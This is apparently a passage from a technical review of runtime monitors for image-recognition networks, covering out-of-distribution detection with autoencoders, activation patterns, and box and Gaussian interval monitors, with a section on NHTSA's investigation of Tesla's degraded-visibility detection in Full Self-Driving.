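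In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos adapted the idea to controllers that have to react within a fraction of a second. They set aside some normal images and recorded the copying error for each. For a new image, the monitor computes a p-value, which is the share of recorded errors at least as large as the new image's error. If 4 of 1,000 recorded errors are that large, the p-value is 0.004. Images from the same distribution as the normal ones get a p-value below 0.01 about one time in a hundred, so the designer can choose the false alarm rate of this check in advance.

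One p-value is weak evidence, so the method uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The monitor draws several codes for each image, obtains a copy and a p-value from each, and combines the p-values into a score that rises steeply when many of them are small. In simulations of an emergency braking system and a self-driving controller, the method gave few false alarms and took about as long to run as the networks it monitored. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, and how many foreign images the monitor catches depends on how badly the autoencoder copies them.

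### Foreign images with a high density

Some generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in the training set, also assign each image a probability density. A monitor cannot rely on low density alone to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues found that several of these models, including the variational autoencoder, assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on.

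Suppose a model describes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that this description is exactly right for the training images. The logarithm of the density then typically varies by about 39 among the training images. If the numbers in foreign images have a standard deviation of only 0.5, as they might in low-contrast pictures, the logarithm of their density is on average 1,152 higher than that of the training images, so an alarm for low density would never go off.

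An alarm that triggers on unusually high or low density would easily catch these images. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this type in 2019. But a foreign image can also have a typical density, and the test would then miss it.

### Mistakes on ordinary images

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the errors that a network makes on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's structure or the way it was trained, neither of which affects the input. For example, Guérin and colleagues' network mislabelled an unaltered test image of a frog.

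An input monitor's independence from the network also causes false alarms. If engineers replace a network with one that copes well with fog, a monitor built on the old training images will still reject foggy pictures exactly as before. In the runway experiment, the image-statistic monitor rejected 95% of the pictures with the heaviest artificial fog, although the network was right on 71% of them.

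Dario and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in checking the input separately. If a monitor detects unusual activations in a network, the cause may be the image or the way the network processed it, whereas an alarm from a check on the image alone points to the image. They therefore check the operational design domain first, then the image statistics, and only then run the network and a monitor of its internal values.

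### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a monitor of operating conditions already in use in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention and intervene if necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

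NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes, and its opening notice described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002 on 18 March 2026, alleges that the monitor fails to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. Over the same period, the estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents.

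In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres in a second, so an alert one second before impact is of little use to the driver, though it would count as a success in a simple tally of alarms.

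Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency suspects that the crash count is too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such cases. NHTSA also noted a "direct photon-counting" capability, which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

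The public documents do not explain how the detection system works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the algorithm, the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct and false detections, and the time between an obstruction first appearing and the alert. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training data of two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests Tesla trains them on labelled cases of bad visibility, whereas the image-statistic and autoencoder monitors learn only what normal images look like.

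Several of NHTSA's 24 requests concern later changes to Tesla's alarm. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and it requests any tests of how this affected drivers. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking led to more missed detections. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

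Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver alerts, false detections and the radar document. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Reuters, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, carried by KSL, March 2026). It does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case since the August memo.

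## Recording which neurons are on or off

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor that warns when a new image switches on an unfamiliar combination of neurons. It reads a single layer near the output. They chose a late layer because its neurons tend to represent high-level features, such as the wheels of a car, rather than a single edge.

### Comfort zones

Engineers build the monitor after training and leave the network unchanged. They run all the training images through it again and keep those that it classifies correctly. For each of these images, they turn the activations v₁, v₂, … of the chosen layer into bits:

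bᵢ = 1 if vᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

In a layer of five neurons, the activations (0, 2.1, 0, 0.4, 3.0) become the activation pattern 01011. The engineers store a separate set of patterns for each class, such as cars or bicycles.

A new picture of a car may well produce a pattern that differs slightly from all the stored ones. To prevent an alarm in such cases, the engineers widen each set. The Hamming distance H(p, q) between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, so it is 1 for 01011 and 01111. For a chosen tolerance γ, the comfort zone of class c is

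Z(c, γ) = all patterns p with H(p, q) ≤ γ for at least one stored pattern q of class c

At run time, the monitor checks whether the new pattern is in the zone for the class the network chose. If the network classifies a scooter as a car, the monitor searches the zone for cars and raises an alarm if the pattern is not there.

Geometry gives a reason to treat patterns with a small Hamming distance as similar. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the state of every ReLU neuron is fixed, the network reduces to one affine formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, each with its own pattern and formula, and patterns that differ in only a few bits typically belong to nearby regions. The 2018 monitor reads only one layer, so each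 of its patterns covers many of these regions.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern is 001. At γ = 1, the zone also includes the patterns that differ from 001 in one bit, which are 101, 011 and 000. At γ = 2 it contains every pattern except 110, and at γ = 3 it contains all eight, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. In a larger layer, the same γ covers a much smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons there are about a trillion patterns, and the zone around a single stored pattern contains 41 of them at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2.

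Cheng and colleagues choose γ using labelled validation images. They widen the zones step by step until an image that produces an unfamiliar pattern is also likely to be misclassified.

### Binary decision diagrams

Each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has about 6,000 training images. If each gave a different pattern, a zone with γ = 2 could contain almost five million patterns. Cheng and colleagues avoid listing them by storing each zone as a binary decision diagram. This is a branching set of questions about one bit at a time, in a fixed order, that ends in "inside" or "outside". For the widened zone of 001, the questions lead to these results:

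- First bit 0, second bit 0: inside.
- First bit 0, second bit 1: inside if the third bit is 1.
- First bit 1, second bit 0: inside if the third bit is 1.
- First bit 1, second bit 1: outside.

Two of the branches continue with the same question about the third bit, so the diagram stores that question only once. In a large zone, such sharing can save a lot of memory. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, so at most 40 for 40 neurons, however many patterns the zone contains. The software can also widen a zone without listing its patterns. For each bit, it makes a copy of the diagram without the question about that bit, and then it merges the copies.

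The diagram may still become too large to build. Its size depends on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial. The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, it suggests monitoring only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question. Engineers can find these by calculating how fast the score changes with each neuron's activation. If the layer feeds directly into the output, this rate is the weight of the connection. The neurons they leave out may take any value, which makes the zone larger again.

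In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) tried the method on network designs from the 2018 paper and ran out of their 8 GB of memory while building the diagram for a layer of only 84 neurons. For a layer of 40 neurons, they needed 48 seconds to build the monitor and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Their own monitor, which stores ranges of activations instead of bits, checked the same images in 2 seconds.

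### Results on digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues first tested the monitor on a small MNIST network whose last hidden layer has 40 neurons. The network got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. They reported how many images the monitor flagged and what share of those the network had misclassified. The share of all errors that the monitor caught follows from these figures:

errors caught = share flagged × share of flagged images that are wrong / error rate

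For γ = 0 this gives 7.66% × 10.70% / 1.19%, or about 69%.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

The percentages correspond to 10,000 images with 119 errors. With γ = 0, the monitor flags 766 images, 82 of them wrong. With γ = 2, it flags only 60, 19 of them wrong, and misses the other 100 errors. Cheng and colleagues highlight γ = 2 because the monitor then raises no alarm on 99.4% of images, and almost a third of its alarms are real mistakes. But this setting also misses the most errors of the three, which makes it the worst for a safety engineer concerned with how many mistakes get through.

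The patterns carry information about errors. A monitor that flagged 7.66% of the images at random would catch about 7.66% of the errors, and this monitor catches nine times as many. But the paper does not compare it with a threshold on the largest softmax probability, which every classifier already computes.

The second network recognizes 43 kinds of German traffic sign and misclassifies 3.27% of the signs it is shown. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer.

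| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The share of errors caught can't be calculated here, because the 3.27% error rate covers all the signs. The percentages are consistent with about 240 images. In that case, the monitor flagged 79 images at γ = 0, eight of which the network had misclassified, and 11 at γ = 3, six of which it had misclassified. Widening the zone would then have removed 66 of the 71 false alarms but missed two of the eight errors. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but it is based on only eight errors.

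A third of the images produced a new pattern even though the monitor read only 21 neurons. This may be because there were too few training images. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the traffic sign collection has fewer than 1,000 images per class, which was also too few for their own monitor.

Both experiments used small networks and images of the kind the networks were trained on, so they did not test the monitor on anything like the scooter. Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on a network that picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a motorway, but gave no figures.

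### What an alarm proves

Cheng and colleagues write that their monitor, unlike statistical detectors, offers a "sure guarantee", and that this should make it easier to certify. The guarantee is that the monitor raises an alarm only when the new pattern differs in more than γ positions from every pattern stored for the predicted class, which is true by construction. But the network's answer may still be correct when the monitor raises an alarm. It was correct in 684 of the 766 MNIST alarms at γ = 0, and in 41 of the 60 at γ = 2.

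The absence of an alarm proves even less. A pattern may be inside the zone only because the zone was widened, and the network may be wrong even when the pattern exactly matches a stored one. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the network reports a car if a is larger than b and a truck otherwise. A typical car produces (0.9, 0.2) and a typical truck (0.2, 0.9). Both have the pattern 11, so it is in both zones. If glare changes a truck's activations to (0.6, 0.5), the network reports a car, and the monitor accepts the answer because 11 is in the zone for cars.

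The monitor misses this because the bits do not record how large the activations are. In 2020 Cheng proposed using several bits per neuron to record which interval its activation falls in, along with a version that tolerates small changes to the input. The drawback, according to the 2023 tutorial, is that the number of differing bits no longer has a physical interpretation.

A verifier can sometimes prove that every input with a certain pattern of on and off neurons receives the same class. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) defines such a pattern as one group of neurons that must be on and another that must be off, with the rest free. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds these patterns automatically. It trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the neurons of one layer. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as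 "if neurons 2 and 7 are on and neuron 4 is off, the network outputs 5".

One rule for an MNIST network specifies the states of 15 neurons and predicts the answer 2. It applies to 917 training images. In 20 minutes, the verifier proved that the network cannot classify an image covered by the rule as any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The proof covers only images whose pixels stay within the ranges found in those 917 training images.

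Prophecy can also learn rules from a network's mistakes and use them to label new outputs as correct, incorrect or uncertain. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares it with the tools DeepInfer and SelfChecker using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. On an image classifier, Prophecy scored 0.06, DeepInfer 0.62 and SelfChecker 0.68. Balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect examples in Prophecy's training data raised its score to 0.497. The original data probably contained too few mistakes for Prophecy to learn good rules.

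### Stored bits and convolutional layers

Decision diagrams limited the 2018 method to small layers. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) replaced the diagrams with arrays of bits and extended the method to convolutional layers, which make up most of a typical image network.

A convolutional layer slides many small filters across the image, and the outputs of each filter form a grid called a channel. One layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 512 channels of 28 × 28 values, or about 400,000 numbers. By default, the method keeps only the largest value in each channel, which leaves 512 numbers.

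The method sets the smallest p percent of these numbers to 0 and the rest to 1. Zero is no longer a good threshold, because a channel would count as on if its filter responded anywhere in the picture. With p = 50, six channels with maxima of 0.1, 2.3, 0.9, 0.2, 1.7 and 0.4 give the pattern 011010. The pattern records which channels respond most strongly compared with the others, so doubling all six values would not change it.

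To compare two patterns, the monitor uses the XOR operation, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If a stored pattern is 010110 and the new one is 011010, the result is 001100, which contains two 1s, so the distance is 2. A graphics processor can compare the new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel. The smallest distance is the alarm score, so the monitor doesn't need a widened zone. Olber and colleagues keep separate patterns for each layer and class. For one layer, 60,000 patterns of 512 bits take up less than 4 MB. The monitor took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50, a deeper classifier.

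No single layer or value of p worked best in all cases. Olber and colleagues chose both by testing how well each layer separated the training images from a set of foreign images, and then combined the three to nine best layers, for example by majority vote. Developers therefore need foreign images to set up this monitor, but did not need them for the 2018 version.

The benchmark uses a third set of images for the test, so that a method can't succeed merely by recognizing the foreign images used to tune it. With seven image collections in different roles and two networks, Olber and colleagues ran 308 experiments. These are the average AUROC values, along with those of the best rival for each network:

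| Network | Activation patterns | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.4% | 88.4% (Mahalanobis distance) |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 85.6% (ODIN) |

The Mahalanobis method and ODIN are both established detectors. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class, and ODIN uses adjusted softmax outputs. The lead on ResNet-50 is too small to mean much, especially since Olber and colleagues picked their best configuration for each network from the benchmark results, while the other two detectors used their published settings.

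Results also vary widely around these averages, depending on the training set. For VGG-16 trained on MNIST, the method separates foreign images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.96%. For the same network trained on CIFAR-10, it reaches 83.6%, compared with 91.5% for ODIN. For ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it reaches about 66%, compared with 81.6% for the best rival method. These figures measure how well the monitor recognizes images from another collection, so they are not comparable with the 2018 results, which count how many of a network's mistakes the monitor caught.

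The method was partly motivated by a theoretical result. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the average number of patterns in a newly initialized network is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. In experiments, the bound also held during training. For a network with a million neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is a one followed by 18,432 zeros. That is tiny compared with the theoretical maximum, which has over 300,000 digits, but no training set could cover more than a minute fraction of that many patterns. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether new images produce familiar patterns.

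More recently, Yahiaoui and colleagues recorded the share of positions at which each channel is on. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, a monitor that used these shares detected clearly foreign images, such as house numbers and textures, with an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 83.5% for a monitor that used the activations of the last hidden layer. For foreign images that resemble the training set, such as those from CIFAR-10, the monitor that used activations did better, with 79.6% compared with 72.1%.

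### Runway features in a landing system

An alarm from a pattern monitor means that a combination of bits is new, but a single neuron often has no meaning a person could name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues first translate the activations into features that people can inspect, then check which of those are active. They aim to meet European aviation guidance that calls for monitoring a network's internal representation.

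Their network is a vision transformer that locates four points on a runway, such as its corners, in pictures taken during the approach. Half of its test images have an average error below about 1.9 pixels. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and computes a vector of 384 numbers for each. Valentin and colleagues then search for 512 fixed directions, which they call atoms, such that every patch vector z is close to a weighted sum of at most eight of them:

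z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values different from zero

Here d₁ to d₅₁₂ are the atoms, and an atom is active in a patch if its x is not zero. Sums of this kind account for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors.

Valentin and colleagues next separate atoms that represent the runway from those that represent the look of a picture. The images come from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. An atom that is active about equally often in all four counts as content, and one that is active mainly in one or two counts as style. To measure this, they divide the standard deviation of the four activity rates by their mean. In an invented example, rates of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% give 0.07, while 0%, 1%, 1% and 38% give 1.6. The half of the atoms with the lower values are defined as content. When they looked at the patches that most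 strongly activated a selection of these atoms, they found threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon.

They estimate that about 82% of the network's reliance on the atoms falls on content, and they take this as evidence that the network relies on the runway itself. However, a second network, which they trained from scratch, scored 80% even though its median error was two-thirds larger. The measure therefore does not distinguish the better network from the worse one.

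For each new picture, the monitor combines the patch vectors, giving more weight to the patches that most influence the answer, and finds the active atoms in the result. With aⱼ = 1 for an active atom and 0 for an inactive one, it computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂))), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

A low score triggers the alarm. The score starts at 0.5 or below because b can't be positive, and an active atom can only raise it or leave it unchanged because no β can be negative. If b is −2 and two atoms have weights of 1.5 and 2, the score is 0.12 with neither active, 0.38 with only the first and 0.82 with both. Training sets most of the weights to zero. At the setting that Valentin and colleagues highlight, the monitor uses 34 atoms on average, and 78% of them are content.

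Valentin and colleagues trained and tested this monitor on images that showed the runway and on crops of the same images that left all four corners outside the frame. The AUROC was 0.96, which shows that 34 bits are enough to tell whether the runway is in view. They had fitted the atoms to the same set of test images that the runway pictures came from, which may have made the task easier. A network can also misplace the corners of a runway that is plainly visible, and the experiment did not test whether the monitor detects such errors. Valentin and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" when the expected features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term for any input on which the network is wrong.

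Unlike a comfort zone, this design raises an alarm when familiar features are missing, whether or not anything new is present. A vehicle on the runway would lower the score only if it made some of the 34 atoms inactive. But an engineer can use an alarm to identify which features the network failed to find. That explanation depends on the division into content and style, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. For example, if all four image sources show mostly clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would be misclassified as content.

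## Recording the range of neuron values

An on-off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 10. A box monitor accounts for size by storing the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on the training images. Cheng and colleagues' proof for the Audi network relied on ranges of this kind. A box monitor would also flag the truck that the network misclassified as a car because of glare. If typical cars produce values between 0.8 and 1 in the first neuron and between 0.1 and 0.3 in the second, the truck's activations of (0.6, 0.5) lie outside both ranges, even though both neurons are on for the truck and for typical cars.

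### Boxes around clusters

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor separately for each class, usually from layers near the output. They run the training images of that class through the network and collect the activation vectors of those it classifies correctly. They then group these vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centre add up to as little as possible. They keep adding clusters until the next one would reduce this total by less than a set fraction, which was 7% in most of their experiments. Finally, they draw the tightest box around each cluster C:

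lᵢ = smallest vᵢ in C, uᵢ = largest vᵢ in C, for every neuron i

At run time, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new vector lies in at least one box of the predicted class.

The paper illustrates this with two neurons, two classes and one cluster per class. The classes are called A and B here.

| Class | Vectors from training | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
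| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

If the network predicts A and the new vector is (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts the prediction. If the vector is (0.20, 0.40), the monitor rejects the prediction because both values are too low for A's box. An on-off monitor would accept it, since both neurons are on, as they are in all four training vectors of class A. The box monitor also rejects a prediction of A for (0.02, 0.35), because only B's box contains that vector.

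A box for d neurons stores 2d numbers, regardless of the number of training images, and checking an input against it takes at most 2d comparisons. On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor took about 0.2 milliseconds per MNIST digit and 0.7 per traffic sign, although it covered several layers. Building it took longer than building the on-off monitor. For MNIST, clustering the vectors took 159 seconds and computing the boxes took another 8.

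To test the monitor on new classes, Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on only some of the classes in a dataset and then showed it images from all of them. A network that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 has to give a wrong answer for a 7. They compared the boxes with an alarm that goes off when the largest softmax probability is below 0.9 or 0.99. The softmax alarm did badly when the network knew only a few classes, because the network was often almost certain about images from the others. (It is itself a simple box monitor, with a range from the threshold to 1 for the predicted class's output and no limits on the other outputs.)

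The boxes never reject an image used to build them, but they do reject some new images of known classes. When Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes to include the test images of the known classes, these false alarms necessarily disappeared. The monitor often still caught almost as many wrong answers as before, so the boxes could grow without taking in many images of unknown classes.

### Empty space inside a box

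A single box per class is often too large, because the vectors of a class can form separate groups and the box also covers the space between them. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which a network assigns six inputs to class 1, four of them correctly. Two of the correct vectors are near (0.1, 0.1) and two are near (0.7, 0.7), while the two errors are near (0.3, 0.3). A single box around all four correct vectors also contains both errors, but a separate box around each pair excludes them.

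Wu and colleagues measure how much space the clusters remove. Take these five vectors:

(0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2)

The single box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second. Wu and colleagues cut each side into as many equal steps as there are vectors, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 cells. A box around the first three vectors touches four cells, and a box around the other two touches three. The clustering coverage is therefore 7/25, or 0.28. In the remaining 72% of the cells, the single box would have accepted a vector and the two smaller boxes would not.

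More clusters leave less empty space in the boxes, but with too many, the monitor rejects ordinary images. In the extreme case, every cluster holds a single vector, each box shrinks to a point, and the monitor rejects almost every new image. Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on an MNIST network, using pictures of clothing as the foreign images. Monitors with few clusters accepted many of the clothing pictures. Those with more clusters rejected more of them, and began to reject ordinary digits only at the finest settings. The number of clusters made no difference for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, so it makes sense to choose the number separately for each class.

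In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also draw a second set of boxes around the vectors of training images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor accepts a new vector if it lies only in a box of correct answers, reports "uncertainty" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate right answers from wrong ones at that layer. However, an accurate network makes few mistakes from which to build the second set of boxes. The network in this paper classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors for ten classes.

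Engineers can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, with five known digits, making every box 9% larger was enough to remove all false alarms. For class A in the two-neuron example, this would extend the first range from 0.30–0.52 to about 0.29–0.53. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) describes a similar filter for questions to a language model fine-tuned for a particular subject. The filter extends each side of a box by a multiple of the cluster's standard deviation in that direction, and developers choose the multiple so that 95% of ordinary questions pass.

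Other shapes have not worked better than boxes. Henzinger and colleagues tried balls, which were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, even though some neurons' values vary more than others. They also tried octagons, which are boxes with additional limits on every pair of neurons. Checking the test images took 121 seconds with octagons in one layer but 2 seconds with boxes in four layers, and the boxes also caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

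### Ranges that allow for small input changes

Some neurons react more strongly than others to a small change in the image, and enlarging every side by the same percentage doesn't account for this. For each training image, Cheng's "provably robust" monitor uses the network to calculate a lower and an upper bound on every monitored neuron's value when each input number may change by up to Δ. The box must contain these bounds, not just the recorded values.

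The small network used earlier to explain verification, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), shows the effect. Take two training inputs, 0.5 and 0.7, and let Δ be 0.1:

| Training input | h₁ recorded | h₂ recorded | h₁ with changes | h₂ with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Box | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 |

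The upper limit rises by 0.1 for the first neuron and by 0.2 for the second, which is twice as sensitive. A new input of 0.75 produces (0.75, 0.5), which the ordinary box rejects and the robust box accepts. An input of 0.9 produces (0.9, 0.8), which both boxes reject.

Exact bounds would take too long to compute in a large network, so Cheng uses the quick method that bounds each neuron separately. The resulting ranges may be wider than necessary but are never too narrow, so an input within Δ of a training image is guaranteed not to cause an alarm. Engineers can also apply the allowance at a later layer instead of at the pixels, where closeness means similar activations at that layer.

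Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that uses camera images to compute where the vehicle should go. The best ordinary monitor raised an alarm on 0.62% of normal images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten frames a second, those rates mean almost four false alarms a minute and fewer than one. Cheng reports that the robust monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment raised no false alarms, but they also rarely raised an alarm on abnormal images.

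The guarantee also means that this monitor cannot raise an alarm when an attacker changes a training image by no more than Δ and the network misclassifies the result.

### Gaussian intervals and a quota

A box makes no assumption about how a neuron's values are distributed, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out that it has to enclose every recorded value. One odd training image can therefore stretch it. For example, if a neuron's values on 1,000 images have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and one further image gives 2.0, the box extends to 2.0.

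Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, instead describe each neuron by a bell curve. For each class, they compute the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of neuron i and store the interval

μᵢ − kσᵢ to μᵢ + kσᵢ

With k = 2, the interval should contain about 95% of the values. In the example, the odd image widens the interval only from 0.30–0.50 to about 0.26–0.54.

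Each interval leaves out one value in twenty, so an ordinary image usually has a few neurons outside their intervals. If a layer has 40 neurons that vary independently, all of them fall inside for only 13% of ordinary images. The monitor therefore counts the neurons that fall outside and raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a quota.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiments with held-out classes, setting the quota so that both monitors had similar false-alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor mostly matched or outperformed the boxes, with a clear lead on CIFAR-10. Results varied widely with the dataset and the number of known classes. The two monitors detected roughly 65% to 95% of the unknown digits in MNIST, but only about 10% of the unknown objects in the worst case on CIFAR-10.

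The detection rate also depended on which layers were monitored. On MNIST, monitoring only the last hidden layer detected 73.5% of the unknown digits, while monitoring only a layer three steps earlier detected 44.6%. Monitoring the last three hidden layers together detected 79.5%.

### Clusters of Gaussian intervals

The Gaussian monitor has the same weakness as a single box, because one interval per neuron also covers the empty space between groups. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) therefore clusters the vectors of each class first and computes separate intervals for each cluster. A new vector must meet the quota for one of the closest clusters.

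They also changed the test. They counted only inputs on which the network was wrong, and left out foreign or distorted images that it still classified correctly. They set every monitor to raise an alarm on 10% of the ordinary images that the network gets right. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each monitor caught:

| Network and type of error | Three clusters | No clusters | 2021 monitor |
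|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 21.7% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 19.5% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 32.4% | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pictures of traffic signs | 39.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary test images | 49.9% | 21.7% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs, random noise | 44.5% | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| Traffic signs, changed contrast | 97.3% | 87.9% | 97.3% |
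| Traffic signs, Chinese signs | 62.8% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

Clustering helps, but the CIFAR-10 results are still poor. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of images would catch 10% of the errors, so the clustered monitor does only about twice as well as chance on ordinary images. Without clusters, the alarm goes off less often on wrong answers than on right ones. This may be because unclear images produce moderate values, which fit inside a wide interval. At ten frames a second, a 10% false alarm rate would also mean about one false alarm a second.

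The clustered monitor reads the weighted sums before the ReLU function is applied. When Hashemi and colleagues used the values after ReLU in the same layer, the monitor caught 1.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, down from 21.7%. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so the monitor can no longer distinguish a slightly negative sum from a very negative one.

Reading fewer neurons did much less harm. The monitor caught 19.6% of these errors when it read only the quarter of the neurons that most influence the class score. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance, which directly accounts for correlations between neurons, caught 24.2%, slightly more than the clustered intervals, but it did worse when clustering was added.

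### Street scenes with many objects

An object detector finds many objects in one image, so there is no single predicted class whose intervals the monitor could use. An image with a car and a pedestrian would count towards the intervals of both classes, although the pedestrian might affect only a few neurons. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues therefore ignore the classes and compute one interval per neuron from all the training images in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022). They argue that this is reasonable because street scenes share a general setting.

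They tested the method on PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes. They computed the intervals from 500 images and used another 100 to set the alarm. For a new image, the monitor calculates what share of these 100 have at least as many neurons outside their intervals, and raises an alarm if that share is 5% or less. The following results are for the last hidden layer, with 100 images in each test:

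| Images | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Random noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
| Random noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
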